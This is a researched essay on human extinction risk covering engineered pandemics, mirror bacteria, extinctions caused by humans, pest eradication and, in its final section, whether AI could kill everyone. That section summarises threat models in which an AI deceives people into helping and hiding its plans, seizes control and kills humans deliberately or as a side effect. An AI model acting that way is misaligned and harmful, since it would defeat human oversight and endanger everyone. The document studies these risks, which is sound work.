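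Experts disagree widely about the risk from engineered pandemics. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie judged the chance of extinction from an engineered agent to be extremely low, but did not rule it out. They estimated it by several crude methods, and the results differed by orders of magnitude. The highest estimate, a 2% chance of extinction by 2100, was the median answer in an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics over the next century at 1 in 30.

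Part of the gap arises because Ord's figure covers existential catastrophe, not extinction alone. The rest depends on how likely a global catastrophe is to become an existential one. Suppose there is a 50% chance this century of an engineered pandemic severe enough to be a global catastrophe. To reach 1 in 30, about one such pandemic in 15 would have to end in existential catastrophe. If only one in 10,000 did, the risk would be 1 in 20,000. There are no past cases to help choose between those numbers. In its study of AI and extinction, RAND also did not rule out extinction from an engineered pandemic, though it judged that killing everyone that way would be extremely hard.

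### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries described a possible organism, a mirror bacterium, that might avoid both immunity and separation. Many molecules in living things have a handedness, or chirality, meaning they could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, and it can't evolve from ordinary life, because evolution works in small steps and all the molecules would have to flip at once. The scientists concluded in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Most of them had at first doubted that the danger was serious, and some had once hoped to create such an organism.

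Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror-image proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells need to inspect, and they don't reliably trigger antibody production. Ordinary bacteria regularly get in through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy person's defences clear them. If those defences barely responded to a mirror bacterium, it might keep multiplying until it killed its host. It would need no special adaptation to humans, so it might also infect animals and plants.

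That breadth distinguishes mirror bacteria from the pathogens that cause ordinary pandemics. The viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect them, and many other predators might be unable to digest them. Adamala and colleagues fear that the bacteria could persist in soil and water, move around with animals, and expose people repeatedly. The final-size equation would then not apply, because people would still catch the infection from the environment after the last human case had ended. This would be the reservoir problem of the Christmas Island rats on a global scale. An island under quarantine could keep out ships but not birds, and its crops and livestock might be as vulnerable as its people.

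Medicine would offer limited help. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that only a few existing antibiotics are expected to work, and that new drugs and vaccines should be possible but would be hard to make and distribute in time. Protecting every affected species would probably be impossible. Simpler defences such as heat, bleach and fine filters don't depend on the handedness of molecules, so a well-equipped group might use them to survive for a while. But if the mirror bacteria never went away, the group would have to keep them out and grow safe food indefinitely. Even a small chance of failure each year would add up, as it would in any refuge from a permanent change.

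This argument is a chain of inferences about mirror bacteria, which don't exist. Adamala and colleagues say that they cannot rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but they give no probability that everyone would die. One weak inference is that a mirror bacterium would find enough food, since it could not use many of the nutrients that ordinary bacteria eat, though they think enough others are available. The inference that it would evade immune systems is also weak. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland 2026) reports that computer simulations support the concern about antibiotics, but that the evidence for immune evasion is less certain. Some of the sugars that immune systems use to tell foreign cells from their own occur in both forms in nature, so the body may detect mirror cells better than the warning suggests. Paul-Enguerrand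 Fady, a biosecurity expert quoted there, wants researchers to test this with experiments that don't bring a mirror organism closer to being made.

The scientists Cara (2026) consulted for *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* ranged from terrified to entirely unworried. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, accepts that a mirror bacterium might escape recognition in principle, but points out that nobody knows whether it would be viable or competitive outside a laboratory. *Mirror Life: Through the Looking Glass of Biology* opposes a ban on research. It cites the argument that biologists have predicted disasters before, from gene splicing to genetically modified crops, and that the benefits arrived but the disasters didn't. That record is a fair reason to be suspicious of new alarms, but ordinary immune systems and predators could still attack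 the earlier organisms, and they might not be able to attack mirror bacteria.

### Efforts to keep mirror life from existing

Most estimates suggest that a mirror organism might become feasible in 10 to 30 years. RAND's November report, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), still gives that range. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that a concentrated effort could shorten that time. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no research group is known to be trying to make one, though public funders in the United States, China and Europe backed work towards mirror cells as recently as 2019.

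Since the warning, several American funders have said they won't pay for attempts to create mirror life. A statement signed at a 2025 biotechnology conference opposed creating it unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but none was in place as of February 2026. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for a global forum to agree on red lines well before the technology is ready. *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (National Academies, 2026) finds that artificial cells in general don't create fundamentally new kinds of risk, but gives a mirror microbe as an example of something current oversight isn't designed to handle.

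The main dispute is over which research to restrict. Individual mirror-image molecules can't reproduce, and some could make longer-lasting drugs, so even Adamala and colleagues want most of that research to continue. It's harder to agree about larger components that would be useful to drug makers but would also bring a mirror organism closer. At a 2026 debate at WHO, described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher argued for a few narrow red lines instead of sweeping rules. Participants also discussed who was funding the warnings, since much of the recent campaign is associated with philanthropies concerned about existential risk. That is a reasonable question, but the funders' motives don't affect whether immune cells can recognise mirror proteins.

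Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that governments can't wait for warning signs, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to work with China in particular, to share risk assessments openly, and to commit itself never to build a mirror organism, even if it suspects that someone else is building one. Otherwise, a secret race to study the threat could end up creating mirror life. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports a possible way to detect mirror life, which might help reveal an escape or a breach of an agreement. But detection would come late for an organism that could spread through soil, water and wildlife, so nearly all of humanity's protection would have to come from never making it.

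## Extinction caused by another species

Unlike a pathogen, which adapts only through mutation and selection, a hunting animal can choose to follow its prey into new country, learn from failed attempts, and eat something else when one kind of prey runs short. Humans are protected by their wide range, varied diet and ability to learn, but these traits have also made them unusually dangerous to other species. The extinctions humans have caused are therefore the best evidence of what a widespread, adaptable species can do to another.

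People have wiped out other species mainly by killing animals faster than they could breed, taking the food and land the animals needed, and changing the environment as a side effect of doing something else. The last two, unlike the killing, don't require people to have any interest in the animals.

Most of the species that humans have wiped out had small ranges. *How many species has humanity driven extinct?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites an official list of 927 species that have died out since 1500 and another 1,381 that probably have. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports that islands make up about 5% of the world's land but account for 61% of extinctions since the 1500s, which is about 30 times as many per square kilometre as on the continents. A wide range therefore usually protects a species from humans,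 as it protected marine animals in the fossil record, but there have been some striking exceptions.

### How a little extra killing can end a slow-breeding species

Imagine a large, slow-breeding animal, something like a mammoth, living on land that can support a million of them. A standard model gives the yearly change in its numbers as:

change = r × N × (1 − N/K) − H

A herd grows fastest when it is at half of K, the number of animals the land can support. Without hunting, it then adds rK/4 animals a year, where r is its annual growth rate when food is plentiful. If r is 3% and K is a million, hunters can kill at most 7,500 animals a year without eventually wiping out the species.

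| Killed each year | Share of the original herd | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 0.7% | Herd settles at about 630,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | Extinct in about 240 years |
| 20,000 | 2% | Extinct in about 70 years |

The hunters might not notice what they were doing, because with 10,000 kills a year, about 790,000 animals would still be alive after 30 years. A species whose population could grow by 75% a year would hardly be affected, because it could withstand losing up to 187,500 animals a year.

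Assuming a fixed number of kills is pessimistic, since hunters find fewer animals as the herd shrinks. If they instead killed 2% of the remaining herd each year, about a third of the original number would survive indefinitely. At 4%, the species would still die out, but it would take about 1,200 years. Much then depends on what else the hunters eat. People who lived only on mammoths would go hungry and decline in number as mammoths became rare, but people who lived mainly on deer and fish could go on killing every mammoth they met, much as the black rats of Christmas Island could go on infecting the native rats.

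Humans breed even more slowly than this imaginary animal. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, used the births and deaths of recent hunter-gatherers to estimate that a population with room to expand would grow by about 0.8% a year. An extra 18 deaths a year per 1,000 people would turn that growth into a 1% decline, and a population of 70,000 would be gone in about 1,100 years. *Living on the edge*, a modelling study of Neanderthals, found that a fall of less than 1.5% in the survival of the youngest children would lead to extinction within 2,000 years, and that a fall of only 0.4% would do so in about 10,000 years.

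### Abundant and widespread victims

The passenger pigeon of North America was possibly the most abundant bird in the world. It numbered about 4 billion in the 19th century, half the number of humans alive now, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914. Settlers cleared the forests where it fed and nested. Commercial hunters used the telegraph to find its breeding colonies and the railways to send the meat to market.

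Hunters could wipe out the passenger pigeon without finding every last bird. *Novel evolutionary dynamics of small populations in breast cancer*, which compares the bird's decline to the treatment of tumours, explains that the pigeons relied on huge flocks to escape predators and to find food and nesting sites. Once people had broken up the flocks, the remaining birds did worse and worse. This is an Allee effect, in which individuals breed or survive less well when few others are around. According to *The ecological significance of extremely large flocks of birds*, it is unlikely that any other species relies on large flocks to the same degree. Humans depend on one another too, but they are probably much less vulnerable in this way because they have lived in bands of a few dozen for most of their history.

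Swarms of Rocky Mountain locusts stripped farms across the American West in the 1870s, and the largest is estimated to have contained trillions of insects. Farmers burned, crushed and poisoned them without much effect, yet nobody has collected a live one since 1902. The entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood thinks settlers destroyed the species by accident when they ploughed, irrigated and grazed the few mountain river valleys where it bred between outbreaks. The evidence is circumstantial, but if Lockwood is right, the locust's enormous range gave it little protection because its breeding range was small. Humans can raise children almost anywhere, so they don't have this weakness.

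Large ice-age mammals are a closer match for humans because they were big, slow to breed and often very widespread. Woolly mammoths lived from western Europe to North America. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion cites Wikipedia's tally of 168 lost species but doubts that humans caused all of the extinctions. In Australia and the Americas, the losses came after people arrived. Many of the animals had already survived several swings between cold and warm climates. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans, lost fewer species.

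The main alternative explanation is climate change, because the losses in the Americas overlapped with the end of the last ice age. Archaeologists have also found few sites where people killed the animals. But in the model above, hunters could wipe out a species by killing only 1% of the original herd each year, which might leave few traces. New Zealand is a clearer case, because the climate changed little there. People settled the islands around 1300, and all nine species of moa, a group of large flightless birds, were gone within about two centuries. Moa lived only in New Zealand, so their extinction doesn't show how well a continental range protects a species. The extinction of the mammoths suggests that such a range gives little protection against hunters who spread just as widely.

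### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

Neanderthals are the closest comparison. They lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago and vanished about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after *Homo sapiens* spread through Europe. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* groups the explanations under competition, interbreeding, environmental change and small population size, and notes that more than one could be true.

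Timmermann (2020) argues in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* that competition with *Homo sapiens* caused the extinction. The study simulated how both species migrated and met during the rapid climate changes of the last ice age. Abrupt changes in temperature and vegetation mattered in some regions, particularly northern Europe, but did not explain why Neanderthals vanished everywhere. The model produced a realistic extinction only if *Homo sapiens* was considerably better at exploiting scarce food. *Homo sapiens* could therefore have wiped out the Neanderthals without killing any of them directly, by leaving them too little to eat.

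Vaesen and colleagues' model led to extinction without any competition. They assumed that Neanderthals were as capable as modern humans and simulated populations of different sizes for 10,000 years. Inbreeding alone threatened only populations as small as 50. An Allee effect was much more dangerous. In a small, scattered population, people may struggle to find partners or enough helpers to hunt and raise children. The model represents this as:

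share of women who give birth each year = p × N / (N + A)

Here p is the share who would give birth in a large population, N is the population size, and A is the strength of the Allee effect. Vaesen and colleagues set p at 33%, or one birth every three years. In a population of 1,000 with A at 301, the share falls to 25%, or one birth every four years, and all ten simulated populations died out. Average birth intervals among recent hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so Vaesen and colleagues conclude that even ordinary intervals could have led to extinction.

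This argument has a weakness. If some hunter-gatherer peoples survive with births four or more years apart, the model's death rates are probably too high for them and may be too high for Neanderthals. Nobody has measured A for either species.

The timing also makes it less likely that Neanderthals died out only because their numbers were small. When *Homo sapiens* reached north-western Europe about 47,000 years ago, Neanderthals had existed for at least 383,000 years, apparently in small numbers for most of that time. By a rough rule, a species that has lasted that long has about a 2% chance (7,000 out of 390,000) of dying out in the next 7,000 years for reasons unrelated to the newcomers. Vaesen and colleagues accept that *Homo sapiens* may have contributed by settling between Neanderthal groups, which could have made it harder for those groups to meet and interbreed.

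Several later studies support this idea. *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens' dispersal*, a 2025 preprint, simulated both species in Europe and found that changes in the food supply couldn't explain the Neanderthals' extinction across the continent. The arrival of *Homo sapiens* made extinction more likely, even if the newcomers had no advantage, and links between groups were key to a stable population. ABC Color's *Un estudio vincula la expansión del Homo sapiens con la desaparición neandertal* (2026) reports similar conclusions from a study led by the University of Cantabria, which may be the finished version of the preprint. In a 2026 study described by ScienceAlert, the anthropologist Ariane Burke found that the areas best suited to Neanderthals were less well connected than those best suited to *Homo sapiens*. Burke calls such networks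 a safety net because a group in trouble can learn where the animals have gone or move temporarily into a neighbour's territory.

DNA evidence makes a slow genetic decline unlikely. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, obtained DNA from 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France during the species' last 12,000 years or so. Harmful mutations had not built up over time, and there was no sign of the mating between close relatives that was common among Neanderthals in Siberia. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* found a sharp fall in the effective population size between about 45,000 and 42,000 years ago. That estimate uses only DNA inherited from mothers, but it fits a sudden crash after *Homo sapiens* arrived better than a long decline.

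People outside Africa today get around 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, so the two species certainly interbred. *Homo sapiens* might eventually have absorbed the Neanderthals if they kept arriving in small numbers and having children with them. But Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no recent *Homo sapiens* ancestry in their Neanderthals, although both species were in the region at the time. This counts against absorption but doesn't rule it out, because the children of mixed couples may have grown up among *Homo sapiens*.

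Violence and disease are less likely to be the main cause of Neanderthal extinction. *Living on the edge* argues that Neanderthals were so thinly spread that either could have wiped out some groups but not the entire species. If disease had cut infant survival by 10%, the species would have died out much faster than the archaeological record suggests.

*Homo sapiens* most likely finished off the sparse Neanderthal population by taking its food, cutting its groups off from one another, or both. Neanderthals lived from western Europe to Siberia, but by one estimate they numbered only 5,000 to 70,000. Humans now number over 100,000 times the higher figure. But a large population is not much of a defence against a competitor that takes food and land, because the competitor can keep expanding until little is left for anyone else.

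### What it takes to eradicate an adaptable animal

Nobody planned the extinction of the Neanderthals or the locust. Eradication is the deliberate removal of every member of a species from an area or from the world, and people have often attempted it against rats, goats and other generalists that damage farms or native wildlife. Bomford and O'Brien (1995), in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, set out six conditions:

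1. Hunters remove animals faster than the survivors can replace them, however few are left.
2. No animals come in from outside.
3. Every animal that could breed is at risk.
4. Hunters can detect the animals even when very few remain.
5. Eradication is better value than keeping numbers down indefinitely.
6. The law and the public allow it.

A campaign will fail if it doesn't meet all of the first three. The others mostly determine whether it is worth trying.

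The first condition is hard to meet because animals often breed faster after a cull, when the survivors have more food. If a population grows by a fraction g each year, hunters have to remove more than g/(1 + g) of it each year to make it shrink.

| Animal | Yearly growth | Share to remove each year |
|---|---|---|
| Feral pigs | 86% | 46% |
| Feral goats | 75% | 43% |
| Feral donkeys | 23% | 19% |
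| Feral horses | 20% | 17% |
| Humans, at their fastest recorded growth | 2.2% | 2.2% |

The last few animals in a population are the hardest to remove. Bomford and O'Brien quote another researcher's warning that "an operation that kills 99% of the population is a failure." Hunters took 12 years to get rid of the goats on Raoul Island, a New Zealand island of only 29 square kilometres. The survivors of each cull learned to avoid people and dogs. Plants grew back, which gave the goats more food and cover, and their birth rate doubled. The last five cost $10,000 each to remove, and it took 1,000 days of hunting to find and kill the final one.

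Successful campaigns often change methods to deal with the survivors. On Kapiti Island, also in New Zealand, hunters cleared possums with traps, poison and trained dogs. Elsewhere, hunters have released radio-collared "Judas goats", which join the remaining wild goats and reveal where they are. This method relies on goats seeking company, so it doesn't work on less sociable animals such as pigs.

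### Success on islands and failure on continents

Spatz and colleagues compiled records of 1,550 attempts to eradicate introduced vertebrates from 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. The success rate was 88%, both overall and for rats. It was 92% for hoofed mammals, and about 70% of those attempts targeted goats. On inhabited islands, the rate was 82%. Rats and goats are among the most adaptable animals, but their adaptability gave them little protection once people could reach the whole population.

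These figures leave out islands that the animals later reinvaded. Rats returned after 135 campaigns, and counting those as failures would lower the success rate of rat campaigns from 88% to 72%. Most of the islands were also small. At least half of the successful rat campaigns took place on islands of roughly 10 hectares or less.

People can sometimes eradicate a species even from a large island. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* reports that a campaign cleared goats from Isabela, a Galápagos island of 4,630 square kilometres. Rats survived an eradication attempt on Henderson Island, which is about a hundredth of the size. Goats are easier to eradicate because hunters can spot them from helicopters, whereas rats have to find and eat poison.

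In the mid-1990s, Bomford and O'Brien knew of no continent where anyone had eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate. A campaign in Scotland eradicated an isolated population of fewer than 5,000 muskrats, but campaigns in mainland Europe, where muskrats were widespread, failed. In one Australian nature reserve, managers believed they had removed every resident fox, but they had to keep laying poison around the edges because young foxes kept arriving. *Quantitative decision support for eradication* says that newer methods work on larger islands and some mainland areas. Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, still expects difficulty keeping pests from returning to cleared parts of the mainland.

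An eradication campaign can succeed across a continent or the whole world if it covers the target's whole range. Smallpox once infected people on every inhabited continent, but health workers eliminated it by tracing cases and vaccinating the people around them, helped by the virus having no animal host from which to return. The last natural case was in 1977. The United States and its neighbours used sterile males to eliminate the screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat living flesh, from North America and most of Central America. They did not eliminate it further south, and it has since spread back into Mexico.

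Generalist species tend to survive extermination campaigns that are local, short or limited to one method, because some animals escape and repopulate the area. They are much more vulnerable to an agent that keeps going, changes its methods as survivors adapt, and covers their whole range at once.

### How far this applies to people

Humans would be easier to eradicate than goats in two respects. Humans breed so slowly that a campaign could succeed by removing slightly more than 2% of them a year, even if the survivors had children as fast as humanity ever has. Many mainland pests have survived eradication campaigns because others moved in from outside, but a worldwide campaign would leave no humans outside it to replace those killed.

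Putting every person at risk would be harder, because people are scattered and some could hide for years on stored food. But they are fairly easy to detect, since they usually make fires, grow crops and use radios. They could give up some of these habits once they knew someone was looking for them, but living without fire or farming would kill many of them too.

The greatest difference between humans and the animals eradicated from islands is that humans can understand a threat and organise against it. The goats on Raoul Island learned to run from hunters, but they couldn't warn goats on other islands, cut off the hunters' supplies or persuade them to stop. Humans could do all of this and also attack whoever was hunting them. None of the island campaigns faced an opponent like that, so their success rates are very weak evidence about the odds of eradicating humans.

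Human history offers some limited evidence. The Nazis and their collaborators murdered about six million of Europe's roughly nine million Jews. Many of the survivors had fled, hidden or resisted, but the killing ended because other countries defeated Germany. A campaign against all of humanity would leave no outside power to intervene. But no human government has tried to kill everyone, and one that did would lose the support of its own people.

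Organisation also helps only if people recognise the danger in time to act. Modern statistics would quickly reveal an extra 18 deaths a year per 1,000 people, which a scattered population of hunter-gatherers might never have noticed. It is harder to see a threat in a competitor that gradually acquires land, energy and food by means that look legal or useful. People would also need enough power to stop it. Some researchers compare AI to a second species because it might be able to anticipate human resistance in a way that no animal can.

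## Whether AI could kill every human

In May 2025 the RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They hypothesized that humans are too adaptable and dispersed for AI to wipe out, then tried to refute this by looking for one scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

Vermeer explains in Scientific American that the team asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. A global catastrophe or the collapse of society didn't count as extinction. The team worked out how an AI might exploit three dangers that people often call existential: nuclear war, disease and climate change.

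### RAND's three scenarios

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length, lists three ways AI could bring about a nuclear war. A government might give AI a part in decisions about nuclear weapons, AI might mislead officials with propaganda or false technical data, or it might gain control of the weapons without permission. But the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, and concluded that even launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors. People are too spread out to target them all, there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would make less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

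The team found disease harder to dismiss. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, but the team judged that an engineered attack could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off as soon as they understood the danger. An AI would have to find those people and kill them some other way, after the pandemic had probably shut down the power stations and data centres it ran on. The team couldn't rule out extinction in this scenario or tell whether it was likely.

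Ordinary global warming would not be enough either, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of these gases would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The study calls this a true extinction threat that could refute the study's hypothesis, although its authors were unsure what AI would contribute. Whoever attempted it would have to hide a huge industrial programme from the rest of the world.

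The adaptability argument therefore did well against nuclear weapons, less well against disease, and badly against a deliberately overheated planet.

The nuclear result is also less reassuring than it looks because, as the study notes, a capable attacker would probably combine several methods. For example, a disease might not have to stay more than 99% lethal if nuclear attacks on the surviving population centres followed it. Twelve thousand warheads are more than enough to destroy a few hundred settlements if the attacker knows where they are. The survivors would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

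RAND examined only three dangers, all already familiar. That is a sensible start, but we can learn little from it about dangers that nobody has thought of, and a very capable AI might find some.

### Four things an AI would need

The study concludes that an AI could not cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

1. The aim of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
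3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing.
4. The ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

The last requirement arises because catastrophes tend to leave survivors. The AI's first attack would probably not kill everyone, so it would have to keep attacking after the society that supplied its electricity had collapsed.

Vermeer describes each scenario as immensely challenging and says none could happen by accident. But he thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

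Listing four separate requirements can make the danger look smaller than it is, because the last three all depend on general competence. An AI that had one of those three would probably acquire the others. If each of the four had an independent 10% chance of being met, the chance of all four being met would be 1 in 10,000. If the last three were always met together, with a 10% chance, and the aim had a separate 10% chance, it would be 1 in 100.

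Vermeer opposes halting AI development over such an uncertain risk, given AI's expected benefits. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, monitoring more closely for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. The first three would also help against human attackers.

### An AI that gained control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. The paper objects that RAND imagined an AI attacking people who were still free, whereas conquerors seldom need to kill many of the people they want to rule. In May 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one for every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country of 9 million surrendered. That ratio is too low because it leaves out everyone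 who died in the four days of fighting before the bombing, but the general point about conquest is sound.

An AI might not need much force. The Observatory suggests that it could spread persuasive stories through the media, or steal money and hire people. Once in control, it could bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time. In a discussion below the article, a defender of the reply adds that the AI would have "billions of years" to carry out its plans.

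This would be a case of loss of control, a state in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that hold decisive power. The probability of extinction by this route is:

P(extinction) = P(lasting AI control) × P(everyone dies, given that control)

The adaptability argument mostly concerns the second factor, and the reply does answer that part. A permanent ruler of the whole world could keep looking for anyone who escaped, and no people could arrive from outside to replace the dead, as new animals do with many pests. The ruler wouldn't have to kill anyone if it could stop people from having children, because the species would then be gone in a little over a century.

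Killing also becomes much easier once the killer is in charge. In the occupied Netherlands, the Germans and their collaborators murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews.

But the reply contains much less about the first factor. The Rotterdam example shows that a modern army can subdue a small neighbour, but not that an AI could subdue every country, including several with nuclear weapons. Being spread across many countries makes humanity harder to conquer as well as harder to kill. One commenter objected that the reply "moves the goalpost", because RAND had deliberately limited itself to ways of killing everyone. That is a fair defence of the study, but assessing the overall risk also requires considering whether an AI could take power first and what it would do afterwards.

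Unlimited time is also less decisive than it sounds. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI and economic growth, gives the chance that humans are still alive t years after an AI takeover as:

M(t) = e^(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds)

Here m(s) is the risk of extinction at each moment, which can change over time. If it stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. But if it started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, humanity would have an 87% chance of surviving indefinitely. More time makes extinction more likely if an AI keeps trying to kill people or keeps making the planet less habitable. An AI with a settled policy of leaving people alone might never cause extinction, even over billions of years.

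Permanent loss of control and extinction are therefore different outcomes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) makes the same distinction, and says that even if people survived, they would probably be permanently stuck in a worse future, ranging from dystopia to complete marginalisation. That would be an existential catastrophe, and the adaptability argument gives no reason to think it less likely.

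### Gorillas and a second species

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gives a more general reason to expect loss of control in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Humans control the Earth because intelligence lets them organise complex societies and use advanced technology. Ngo argues that unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that they will build AIs far more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs will pursue their own large-scale goals in conflict with human ones, and that the AIs will end up controlling humanity's future, leaving humans as the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

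The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar comparison with gorillas. Humans and gorillas share ancestors, but the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide, and gorillas have no say in it.

Neither argument requires AI to be smarter than every human. Holden Karnofsky argues in the Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AIs of roughly human ability could outnumber people and control more resources. An AI can copy itself as fast as it can get computers to run on, whereas the human population has never grown by much more than 2% a year. An AI would not have to be conscious either, just as a chess program does not have to be conscious to choose moves that lead to checkmate.

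These arguments are about power, and concluding that humans would go extinct takes a further step. Gorillas still exist, though hunting and forest loss have severely reduced their numbers. There are now over 1,000 mountain gorillas, more than there were a few decades ago, because some people chose to protect them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who likes the comparison between species, calls it "very far from airtight logic".

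A powerful species can also have reasons to keep a weaker one alive. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* gives the example of gelada monkeys in Ethiopia, which let wolves wander among their young. The wolves seem to protect the geladas from other predators, and the geladas help the wolves find rodents. Humans similarly look after bees, which are far less powerful than humans.

However, an arrangement like that lasts only while the weaker side has something to offer. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and cars had taken over their work. This decline didn't require any hostility toward horses, and the species survived because enough people liked them. Whether humans would survive too depends on whether any powerful AI had a reason to want them around.

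### People who die as a side effect

RAND's first requirement is that the AI aim at extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argued in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would kill everyone, think no such aim is necessary. They say on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, that the most likely outcome of rushing to build smarter-than-human AI is that it uses up the Earth's resources for some purpose of its own and wipes out humanity in the process. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about people at all, "we tend to die as a side effect". Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, once made much the same point in a blog post quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

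Settlers may have wiped out the Rocky Mountain locust without meaning to, but the locust depended on a few valleys to breed. Humans don't, so an AI would have to change nearly the whole surface of the planet to kill everyone by accident.

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Today this waste heat averages about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre and should eventually warm the planet by around 3°C. By the same ratio, 12°C of warming from waste heat would take about 15 watts per square metre, or some 400 times as much energy as the world uses now. That energy would have to come from fuel or reactors rather than from sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. Even after that much warming, people could live in the far north and in high mountains.

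At 3% growth a year, energy use would take about 200 years to grow 400-fold. If robots could build more robots and power plants quickly enough to double energy use every year, it would take less than nine years. The side-effect argument therefore depends on an industrial expansion far beyond anything in human history. RAND's judgement that extinction couldn't happen by accident is reasonable for an economy like today's, but Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of a much bigger economy that people no longer control.

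Some optimists reply that an AI could easily leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky answers that asking an AI to spare this light is like asking a man with $170 billion for $77, which he could easily afford but would still refuse to give.

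The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI would spare humanity just because doing so would take few of its resources. It is less convincing if the AI cares slightly about people, since rich people do give small shares of their wealth to causes they care slightly about. Soares responds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that making an AI care even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it share human values fully. This is one of the main disagreements about extinction from AI, and nobody has a superhuman AI to test it on. If Soares is wrong, slight concern might be enough to save the species, though perhaps only as a small population on a reserve.

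Soares also suggests that an AI might kill people as a precaution, because people could build a rival AI. Killing them might be easier than watching them forever. This gives the AI a strong reason to kill engineers and people in government, but a weak one to kill subsistence farmers in remote highlands, who couldn't build a computer for many generations. The adaptability argument relies most on people like these farmers. An AI that only wanted to prevent competition could destroy the world's chip factories and leave the farmers alone, unless it was thinking centuries ahead or also wanted their land.

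A review in Lawfare argues that the book leaves three questions unsettled: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. The adaptability argument mainly concerns the second question. A 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

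### Losing control by degrees

People might also give control to AI. In the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over more of the work in each, even if no single AI rebels.

Moon, the mathematician on RAND's extinction study, later worked on this problem with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux. They used social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to study what happens as AIs join the groups. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes three ways AIs could take power. Organisations may automate people out of decisions, AIs may in effect become voting members, or AIs may choose which options people see. Boudreaux considers the last the most subtle, because people wouldn't know what the AI had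 left out. The loss of human control could become irreversible if people lost the skills to run things themselves, if removing AI became too costly, or if the AIs declined to hand power back.

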